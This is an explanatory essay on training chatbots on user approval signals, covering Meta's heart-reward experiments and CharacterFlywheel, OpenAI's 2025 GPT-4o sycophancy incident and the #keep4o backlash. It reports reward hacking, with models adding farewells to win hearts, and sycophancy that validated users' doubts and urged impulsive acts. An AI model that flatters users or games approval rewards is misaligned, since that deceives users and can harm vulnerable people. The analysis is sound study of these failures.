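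The researchers measured long-term satisfaction by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI. They ran a logistic regression of retention on first-day reactions, controlling for factors such as how many prompts the user had sent. A ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of retention. For thumbs-up, the same difference was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and for thumbs-down, with 7 per cent lower odds. If the baseline retention rate is 30 per cent, 8 per cent higher odds corresponds to a rate of 31.6 per cent.

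This is weak evidence for using hearts as a target. People who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often, in which case earning more hearts would not improve retention. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the effect would be tiny. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate, and the most heavily trained version in the experiment raised that rate by only 0.028 percentage points. For that increase, the regression would predict a rise of about 0.02 per cent in the odds of retention.

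### Training on hearts

The next step was a reward model that estimates

$$P[\text{Love}]=\Pr(\text{Love reaction}\mid\text{context, response})$$

Han and colleagues trained the model on a million examples from Meta AI. Each contained up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label for whether the user gave a heart. Each conversation supplied one labelled response rather than a comparison between two. Because hearts are very rare, the researchers over-sampled them to make up 10 per cent of the examples. The model's scores are therefore much higher than the real heart rate, but they can still rank responses.

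The reward model did well in two tests. On 5,000 later conversations, a response with a heart had an 85 per cent chance of scoring higher than one without. Han and colleagues also scored the answers of ten earlier chat models to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Each model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions when Meta had tested that model on live users. They concluded that P[Love] could help to decide which models to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

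They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward based on annotators' comparisons and 0.3 to a safety reward. The weight on P[Love] was zero in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. During training, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best, with a KL penalty.

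The researchers randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version. The table combines the live results with offline scores. The safety row gives the percentage of unsafe answers on a test set.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
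| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent in the moderate version (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 18.7 per cent) and by 28 per cent in the aggressive one (18.7 to 37.4 per cent). Both published intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts. After a correction for this, the 28 per cent increase would probably still be statistically significant, but the 9.7 per cent increase might not be.

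P[Love] had risen by 18 and 33 per cent for the two versions, so it predicted the live increases fairly well even after Meta had trained on it. Unlike OpenAI's over-optimised summarisers, these models did gain approval as the reward model predicted, but a heart is a poor measure of whether an answer was useful.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline, which would give the baseline a 56 per cent chance of winning a comparison between the two. Against the moderate version, its chance would be 52 per cent. The loss was therefore modest, but the paper's claim to have maintained helpfulness and safety is somewhat overstated.

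### Why a farewell earns a heart

Responses changed most obviously in tone. They became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. When a user expressed thanks, for example, the baseline's reply included a wish for a wonderful rest of the day, while a higher-scoring answer included a wish for "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

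The models also started saying goodbye. People often end a good conversation by giving a heart to the latest message, which may well be a farewell. The training data then links the heart to the farewell instead of the useful answers that came before it. Responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average response to have a heart, so a model could raise its score by ending a conversation before helping the user.

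The aggressive version did this repeatedly. When one user typed gibberish several times, it answered with a new farewell each time. The paper lists the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking, but its use of "bye" nearly tripled, and in one example it answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you". Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

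Farewells probably account for little of the increase in hearts. If the aggressive version's extra "bye" messages received hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone. It is harder to say whether that tone was a fault, since users who want company may value warmth for its own sake but those who want a fact checked may not.

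None of the P[Love] statistics revealed the farewells. The correlation of 0.95 came from models not trained on hearts, and a release rule based on P[Love] alone would have chosen the aggressive version. The researchers discovered the problem by reading conversations, then counted the word "bye". They also found that P[Love] was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and gave low scores to proper refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

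They suggested that future work reward a predicted heart only when the helpfulness score is also high. This should allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and discourage it at other times. They reported no retention results for the three versions, although the link with retention was a main reason for choosing hearts.

### A product built around engagement

CharacterFlywheel is the model behind a service in which people create, share and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Nie and colleagues said that their aim was to increase engagement. Seven versions preceded the public launch in July 2024, and eight more followed by the spring of 2025.

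Each release supplied data for the next. The team filtered conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and limited any single character to 3 per cent of the sample. Annotators then chose the more engaging of two responses, and the team trained the main reward models on these choices. It trained each new chat model first to imitate high-scoring answers and then with reinforcement learning. If the model passed the offline tests, it went into a seven-day A/B test, in which the new and old models typically each received a tenth of the traffic.

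The reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to late September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices in live chats 61 per cent of the time for its latest batch of data. For the October, November and December batches, its accuracy was 50 to 51 per cent, about the level of chance. By then, the conversations and the models producing them had changed. Reinforcement learning also worked better with recent prompts. A model trained on prompts from traffic to the model just before it achieved 10.6 per cent more engagement per active user than one trained on older prompts.

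Two measures decided whether a release had succeeded:

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{days on which user } i \text{ engaged}}{\text{days in the test}}$$

$$\text{depth}=\frac{\text{total engagement of all users}}{\text{number of users with any engagement}}$$

The total might be the number of messages sent, for instance. Because depth leaves out people who did not engage at all, it can rise when a product drives users away. Suppose five people send 20 messages each during the test and five others send 2 each, so depth is 11. If a new version makes three of the light users stop sending messages, the total falls from 110 to 104, but depth rises to 14.9, a 35 per cent increase. Breadth would fall, so the two measures have to be read together.

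The table shows the change in each measure compared with the model already in use. The last two columns show how often the main reward model scored the new version's answer above the old version's, on user prompts and on prompts from Meta's internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model, users' prompts | Reward model, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
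| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues claim that seven of the eight releases improved both measures, but by their own figures only six did, because breadth fell slightly in version 8. Both improvements were statistically distinguishable from zero in only four releases (10, 11, 13 and 14). Some of the gains also had little to do with learning from preferences. Version 9 introduced image generation, which alone raised breadth by 1.7 per cent over a text-only model, as much as the whole release did. Still, depth rose by 18 per cent in version 11 and 19 per cent in version 13 while breadth also rose, so light users leaving can't explain those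 results.

### Four biases in predicting reactions

Nie and colleagues used annotators' preferences and also trained models to predict what users would do after a response, such as giving a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, writing a comment, or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. Continuation is implicit feedback, like a programmer keeping a suggested edit. The thumbs-up and continuation predictors looked the most promising because they usually agreed with the main reward model about which version was better. But Nie and colleagues decided it was unsafe to use these predictors as direct targets for reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

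*Delayed feedback* penalises good questions. Suppose a user asks for help planning a trip, the chatbot asks about the budget, and the user replies without reacting to the question. The user then gives the full plan a thumbs-up. The question made the plan better, but the data record a reward only for the plan. A predictor trained on such conversations scores long answers higher than clarifying questions.

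The problem in the heart experiment was *ending bias*. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks, flattery and good wishes are common, so the predictor learns to score these highly. Nie and colleagues connected this with the sycophancy that OpenAI had reported in ChatGPT.

A predictor of thumbs-up can do well without judging the response if the base rate of thumbs-up differs between types of use. Suppose that users give a thumbs-up to 2 per cent of responses in romantic role-play and 0.2 per cent in image requests, and that the two uses are equally common. A predictor that ranked responses only by type of use would place a liked response above an unliked one 71 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Someone who saw only this figure might think the predictor had learned a good deal about response quality.

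Base rates also cast doubt on P[Love]'s 85 per cent accuracy. Hearts are concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so the accuracy may come partly from recognising the type of conversation. Han and colleagues had used a public dataset of paired answers to test whether single labelled answers could replace comparisons. When they kept one answer from each pair at random, accuracy fell by only 3 per cent. But the random choice made every type of prompt equally likely to have a positive label, so their test lacked the differences in base rates found in live data. The correlation of 0.95 is better evidence that P[Love] responds to the answers themselves, because each of the ten models answered the same prompts.

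A similar problem arises within a single conversation, where earlier turns can bias the score. A delighted user may approve of almost anything, while an annoyed user may withhold approval from a good answer. Nie and colleagues found that their predictors put too much weight on the user's mood in earlier turns and too little on the latest response. This matters less when the predictor compares several answers to the same prompt, since they share the same history, but it still leaves less information for telling the answers apart.

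More data would not remove these biases, because they come from how users react. For example, users would still give a disproportionate number of thumbs-up to farewells.

### The failure of version 12

In the live test of version 12, released in November 2024, depth fell by 2.9 per cent and breadth did not change. Yet the main reward model scored version 12's answers above version 11's on 70.7 per cent of users' prompts, the highest figure for any release. On internal prompts, it scored them higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward on one kind of prompt, moving the model towards answers that the reward model could not score reliably.

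They now treat a large gap between the win rates on internal and user prompts as a warning, and advise keeping win rates below 65 per cent, ideally around 60. The evidence for that limit is weak. They say later versions kept to it, but version 14 reached 68.1 per cent and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 was also above 65 per cent and did well. The gap matches the results better, since it was 27 points for version 12, which failed, and no more than 11 for any other version. But a rule based on one failure may not predict the next.

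The paper also blames version 12's heavy use of emojis, although its table shows emojis in a smaller share of that version's responses (16.7 per cent) than of version 10's (20.2 per cent). A separate experiment gives stronger evidence of how such habits spread. The team removed every emoji from the text that the reward model saw, so that emojis could not earn reward directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the model copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The team therefore began cleaning the training prompts as well as checking the reward.

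After version 12, Nie and colleagues used the thumbs-up and continuation predictors only to add extra scores to the ranking in *rejection sampling*, in which the winners of best-of-n sampling become examples to imitate if they score highly enough. This limits the damage because the predictors can only affect the selection of answers that a model already writes, but the protection depends on not repeating the process too often. The heart-trained versions of Meta AI had also learned from the best of four answers, and they acquired their farewells over roughly 10,000 training steps.

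### What engagement leaves out

Both papers come from Meta, which built the products. Meta withheld the absolute engagement figures, and outsiders cannot repeat tests on its users. But random assignment in live use gives strong evidence about the behaviour Meta counted, and both teams published failures they could have left out.

The bigger limitation is that the company's measures were indirect. Depth rises whether someone sends a character more messages because they enjoy the conversation, because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them, or because they find it hard to stop. A seven-day test also can't distinguish lasting enjoyment from the appeal of something new. Han and colleagues said explicitly that hearts were a practical stand-in and that they did not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. Neither paper measured an outcome, such as whether users were lonelier or better informed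 a month later.

In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until it had built a new version. Social Media Today's *Meta Bans Teen Access to AI Bot Characters* reports that Meta said the new version would give parents more control. According to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*, an internal document disclosed in 2025 had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with minors. These events don't show that training for engagement caused any harm, but a teenager who spent hours in an unsuitable conversation would have counted towards breadth and depth like any other user.

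Slingshot AI, a smaller company, has since tried to correct for the weaknesses of single signals by combining many of them for Ash, its mental health chatbot. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 signals of users' later behaviour, including agreement, complaints, signs of insight and whether the user returned. They used different combinations of these signals to choose among candidate answers in conversations with simulated users, and a separate model predicted whether each user would come back.

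Choosing answers for message length alone produced longer messages, but also more expressions of distress and lower predicted retention. Choosing for agreement alone raised predicted retention by 1.47 percentage points, almost as much as the 1.54 points from a mixture of 26 signals. The simulated users who agreed more also wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. A company that looked only at retention could hardly have told the chatbot based on agreement alone from the one based on the mixture.

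Slingshot AI deployed only a model trained on the mixture of signals, because it considered the single-signal versions too risky for vulnerable people. In a three-week A/B test with about 6,700 users per version, the new model raised the share of users returning after a week by 2.6 percentage points. Its users also showed more signs of insight and of taking positive action, based on language models' labels of the conversations. The test did not measure changes in depression symptoms. Zhu and colleagues explain that questionnaires burden users and that too many people drop out before finishing them, whereas the system records every return automatically.

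## ChatGPT's updates of 2025 and the return of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI began training ChatGPT on a signal much like Meta's hearts. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and its default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024 and updated several times since. OpenAI began releasing the April update on 24 April and finished the next day. Within hours users were complaining that ChatGPT praised everything they typed.

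The model's other faults were more serious than its flattery. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This was quick because it required no retraining, but it only mitigated the problem. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

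OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company's longer post of 2 May described the training and the pre-release checks in unusual detail for a commercial product.

### What changed in training

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI used reinforcement learning that combined several weighted rewards. These measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users liked it.

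The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory (details ChatGPT keeps from a user's earlier conversations) and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, as Meta's team also found with its predictors of thumbs-up ratings. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it does so in general.

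OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a second reward can tip the balance. Suppose that a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.7. The main reward has a weight of 1 and the new reward is added with weight λ:

$$R_{\text{candid}}=0.8+0.4\lambda\qquad\qquad R_{\text{flattering}}=0.6+0.7\lambda$$

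The candid answer scores 0.2 higher when λ = 0, and its lead shrinks by 0.3 for each unit increase in λ. The two answers tie at λ = 2/3, where the new reward has 40 per cent of the total weight. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes probabilities gradually, so the model doesn't switch from one answer to the other at that point. The last column of the table uses the exact solution of the RLHF objective, with β set to 0.05 and the two answers equally likely before training.

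| Weight λ on thumbs-up | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 55% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 88% |

At λ = 0.6, the candid answer still receives a higher reward, but the model flatters the user 40 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent under the main reward alone.

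Testing changes one at a time may miss the problem. Suppose, in the same example, that better memory lets the model flatter people about things they care about, which raises the flattering answer's predicted thumbs-up from 0.7 to 0.8. A team that tested memory by itself, with no weight on thumbs-up, would find nothing wrong, because the share of flattering answers would stay at 2 per cent. With λ at 0.6, the same change raises that share from 40 to 69 per cent.

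### The checks before release

None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. The offline evaluations, run on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, including on the tests of behaviour, but they did not show whether the model was sycophantic. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the release process.

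The safety evaluations could block a release. They mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, along with the model's answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. They largely left out cases where the model encourages a well-meaning user's bad decision. OpenAI also measured some other misbehaviour, such as hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track overall progress than to block a release.

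OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred side by side, and how much they used the product. By these measures, people liked the update. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up, so an increase in them was weak evidence that the model was better. This kind of test can detect a model that users dislike immediately, but it is poorly suited to detecting one that pleases them too much.

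The only warning came from the experienced staff who talk to each new model before release, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI then had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague unease among a few employees. It launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". A company that lets its staff's taste overrule its customers will often be wrong too, so the better criticism is that no measurement in the release process could have detected the fault that bothered the testers. The favourable numbers showed only that people enjoyed the answers, and were not evidence against the testers' concern.

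### The version called HH

A later New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. It reported that engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH performed best in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

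OpenAI's posts omit that last detail and mention only "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test covers. According to the Times, the rate at which people returned each day or week had by then become an important measure at the company. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

The two accounts also differ on how clearly the testers saw the problem. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user with extravagant language. Three employees recalled that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that happened before the release, as the order of the Times's account implies, it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's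 statement that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The reporters were also told that the cause was training that had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked, a simpler explanation than OpenAI's, in which several changes combined.

The rollback did not restore a candid ChatGPT either. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which the company described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written in a post quoted by Fortune that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates and report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding.

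### What OpenAI promised

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even if they could be judged only by impression and even if the A/B test looked good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also admitted that it had barely announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, and promised to explain future updates and their known limitations.

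In the first post, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Whether this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction over time. If the Times's account is right, HH did well on daily returns, so rewarding return visits, the obvious measure, would have pushed training in the same direction as rewarding thumbs-up.

A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already given some reason to doubt that frequent use is a sign of benefit. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to the Times. This does not show that use made anyone worse, because lonely or distressed people may talk to a chatbot more.

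### A score for sycophancy

OpenAI released its next default model, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, says that the company took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI chose this over another change to the system prompt because prompts have a more limited effect on behaviour than post-training.

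OpenAI then measured the result in two ways. The offline evaluation used fixed messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a sycophantic reply, with lower scores indicating less sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145, and GPT-5's fast model, which replaced it, scored 0.052. GPT-5's slower model, which reasons before answering, scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also checked a random sample of responses to real users. Sycophancy was 69 per cent less prevalent than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less prevalent among paying users.

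The live result is more convincing, because a model can learn to behave well on the sort of prompt used in a test. It agrees fairly well with the offline result, a fall of 64 per cent. But the card gives only the relative change. A fall of 75 per cent could be from 8 responses in 100 to 2, or from 8 in 10,000 to 2, and these would mean very different things for users. OpenAI had also used its measure of sycophancy as a training target. As with any proxy, a model might learn to avoid the flattery that the scorer detects while still agreeing with users too readily in ways that the scorer misses. The published figures cannot rule this out, since the card does not show that the scoring used for evaluation was independent of that used for training.

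GPT-5 also improved in other ways that users would be expected to value. On prompts representative of ChatGPT's traffic, its fast model gave 44 per cent fewer responses containing a major factual error than GPT-4o did. GPT-5 did not improve on every measure, and was significantly worse than GPT-4o on two categories of disallowed content, for instance. But by most of the measures OpenAI published, it was more accurate and flattered users less.

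### The demand for GPT-4o

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it also removed GPT-4o from the menu for most users, after 451 days as the default. Many users wanted it back, and protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, Altman acknowledged the complaints and OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

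*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag on X from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or a unique personality, 13 per cent described dependence on it for work, and 6 per cent did both. Some people had given the model a name and wrote about it as if it were a friend who had died. Others had spent months learning how to get good creative work out of it and found that their methods no longer worked. More than half the posts fitted none of the study's categories, so these percentages understate how common each motive was among people who gave one.

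A third complaint was that users had no say in the change. Lai searched the posts for words describing a loss of choice and, separately, for language about rights and consent. Rights language appeared in 28 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 15 per cent of the rest. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the figure was 52 per cent. Talk of grief and friendship did not rise similarly. Thirty-one posts are too few to establish a threshold, and the study can't show that the loss of choice caused people to protest. It does suggest that part of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change, which comparing the two models' answers would not have revealed.

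Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, had 490 paid evaluators compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 850 conversations on subjects such as life advice, venting and casual chat. Each prompt went to both models, and the evaluators did not know which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48 per cent of conversations and GPT-5 in 43 per cent. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but with 850 conversations the sampling error on the five-point lead is about six points either way, so the lead may be due to chance.

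The evaluators flagged sycophancy in 9 per cent of GPT-4o's responses and 2 per cent of GPT-5's. They noticed the difference that OpenAI had measured, but still liked GPT-4o at least about as much as GPT-5. Some found GPT-4o's warmth false or unhelpful. One, who had wanted practical advice about dating, objected to being told "you're worthy of love, just as you are". Another felt that GPT-4o had understood the vulnerability behind a question while GPT-5 had only answered it. The test left out technical questions, where GPT-5's advantages should have been greatest. Evaluators also used the two anonymous models for only an hour or so, so the test provides some evidence about the models' manners but very little about what a person loses when a model they have used every day for a year disappears.

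### How far protest represents users

The 1,482 posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts. Wu (2026), an independent researcher, gathered a much larger collection for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, with 61,846 original posts that used the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, in 38 languages. These also came from relatively few accounts (6,270, or about ten posts each). ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so even if each account belonged to a different user, the accounts would represent fewer than one in 100,000 of them.

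The protest can still matter despite these numbers, because most people who dislike a change to a product never write about it. But the numbers do mean that the volume of posts can't be converted into a share of users. A search for #keep4o also finds mainly people who want to keep GPT-4o, so the collected posts can't show how many others were glad of the change or never noticed it.

The posts are much better evidence about why people objected. Of the 22,879 posts in which Wu's method found an explicit reason, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent the model's style and the quality of its responses, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could have up to two reasons. The two most common demands were for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility (46 per cent of posts with an explicit demand) and to restore or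 keep access (42 per cent).

These percentages are provisional. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, coded the posts. Wu had checked its coding of reasons on 200 posts but had not yet checked its coding of demands in the same way. For the six main reasons, agreement between one human researcher and the majority of five models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

Reddit gives a broader view because its forums about AI products also include people who like a new model. For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou collected 668,063 posts from 20 such forums and used a language model to label posts about a single model as positive, neutral or negative. They then compared equal periods before and after each release. After GPT-5, the negative share rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5, the worst reception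 of any OpenAI release they studied. The negative share of posts about OpenAI had been growing since 2022, but by just over 0.1 points per week, far too slowly to explain the jump.

Complaints grew most about the removal of a familiar model, a perceived decline in performance and inconsistent behaviour. This fits Lai's finding that the complaints involved both attachment and work. After the next version, GPT-5.1, users became less angry but not enthusiastic.

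The share of negative posts can change without users changing their opinions, because a release also changes who is posting. The clearest example in the study is DeepSeek R1. Posts that mentioned only one of DeepSeek's models rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 after it, and the negative share rose by 16 points, more than it did for GPT-5. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute this largely to newcomers who wanted to use the model and found it overloaded. They also warn that people in these forums are probably more technical than most users and quicker to adopt new products.

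User protest can therefore reveal a fault or a loss that a company's measurements have missed, and describe it in enough detail to investigate. In April, complaints on social media exposed in two days a problem that the A/B test had not. However, protest doesn't show how many people are affected. Many users objected in April that ChatGPT was too agreeable, and many objected in August that it was no longer warm enough, but nobody has shown whether these were the same people. OpenAI could have found out by surveying a random sample of users, including those who had said nothing, but neither of its posts on the April update reports such a survey.

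### The withdrawal of February 2026

GPT-4o's second period in ChatGPT lasted about six months. From September 2025, ChatGPT might switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o, which started another dispute. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It added that newer versions had more personality and let users adjust traits such as warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

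OpenAI's figure of 0.1 per cent appears to cover all users, most of whom could not have chosen GPT-4o. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers had a menu of models. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those with a choice. People may also have given up on the model because of the switching. Even so, the figure shows that regular use of GPT-4o had become rare. Nobody could have learned this from #keep4o, where posting reached its eight-month peak around the withdrawal.

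Three days before the deadline, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to build substitutes. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface for building its models into other programs, but it was not quite the same model. According to Wu, OpenAI removed the API version that matched ChatGPT's later GPT-4o on 17 February, and the newest fixed version left was from November 2024. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had shaped partly in response to the protest, did not last long either, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives its withdrawal date as 11 March.

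### Choice and longer-term interests

Whether OpenAI was right to restore GPT-4o, or to withdraw it, depends partly on whose judgement should count. One position is that adults should decide for themselves which model they talk to, because they know what they use it for. A novelist who works better with a warm, talkative model is not wrong to prefer it to a more accurate one, and some of the people in Lai's study credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety or depression. Withdrawing something that people rely on can itself do harm. To override users for their own good, a company also has to know what is good for them, and OpenAI sees what they write to the model but not the rest of their lives. OpenAI leaned towards this position in its January announcement, where it wrote of "treating adults like adults".

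The opposing position is that a preference formed by using a flattering product is poor evidence that the product is good for the user. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a false belief will usually approve of the chatbot. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, since some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway. But until the crisis came, these people's thumbs-up ratings and daily visits would have counted as success. Gretchen Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had worked on policy research at OpenAI and had tested how its earlier models responded to vulnerable people.

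The argument for choice applies much better to August than to April. Subscribers who selected GPT-4o from a menu had made a decision, and many had compared it with the alternative. Nobody had chosen HH, the April version. OpenAI changed the default for everyone with hardly any explanation, and most people keep the default. Respect for choice therefore supports offering different styles and describing them honestly, but it doesn't justify making the default more flattering because people in an A/B test clicked on it.

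Much of the disagreement would disappear if a model could be warm without agreeing with things that are false or unwise. OpenAI's adjustable personalities depend on this being possible. Experiments can test whether a model can be both warm and candid, and some have measured how sycophantic advice affects the people who receive it.

The company also benefits from respecting users' choices when they choose to use the product more. In October 2025, according to the Times, the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set the goal of raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

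OpenAI has since added measurements that do not depend on user approval. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, and that an update on 3 October reduced by 65 to 80 per cent the replies that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI used language models to grade the answers of the August and October versions in the addendum's safety tests.

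A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a test of emotional reliance among its evaluations for users under 18. The test uses difficult examples drawn from real use to score how well the model keeps to standards written for teenagers, such as not presenting itself as a substitute for relationships with people. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that because the examples are deliberately hard, the results do not show how often the model breaks these standards in ordinary conversations. OpenAI has largely chosen to put teenagers' longer-term interests first. It applies part of the same standard to adults, whom the model should not encourage to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it, even if they enjoy the conversation.

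## Coding assistants: kept edits, benchmark scores and developers' ratings

Unlike conversation, code can be run to check whether it works. Early coding assistants suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. Newer ones are *agents*, which read files, run commands and change many parts of a program before reporting back. Companies train and compare these agents largely with automatic tests. But better test results don't always mean that programmers keep more of an agent's work, rate it more highly or save more time.

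### Patches that pass the tests

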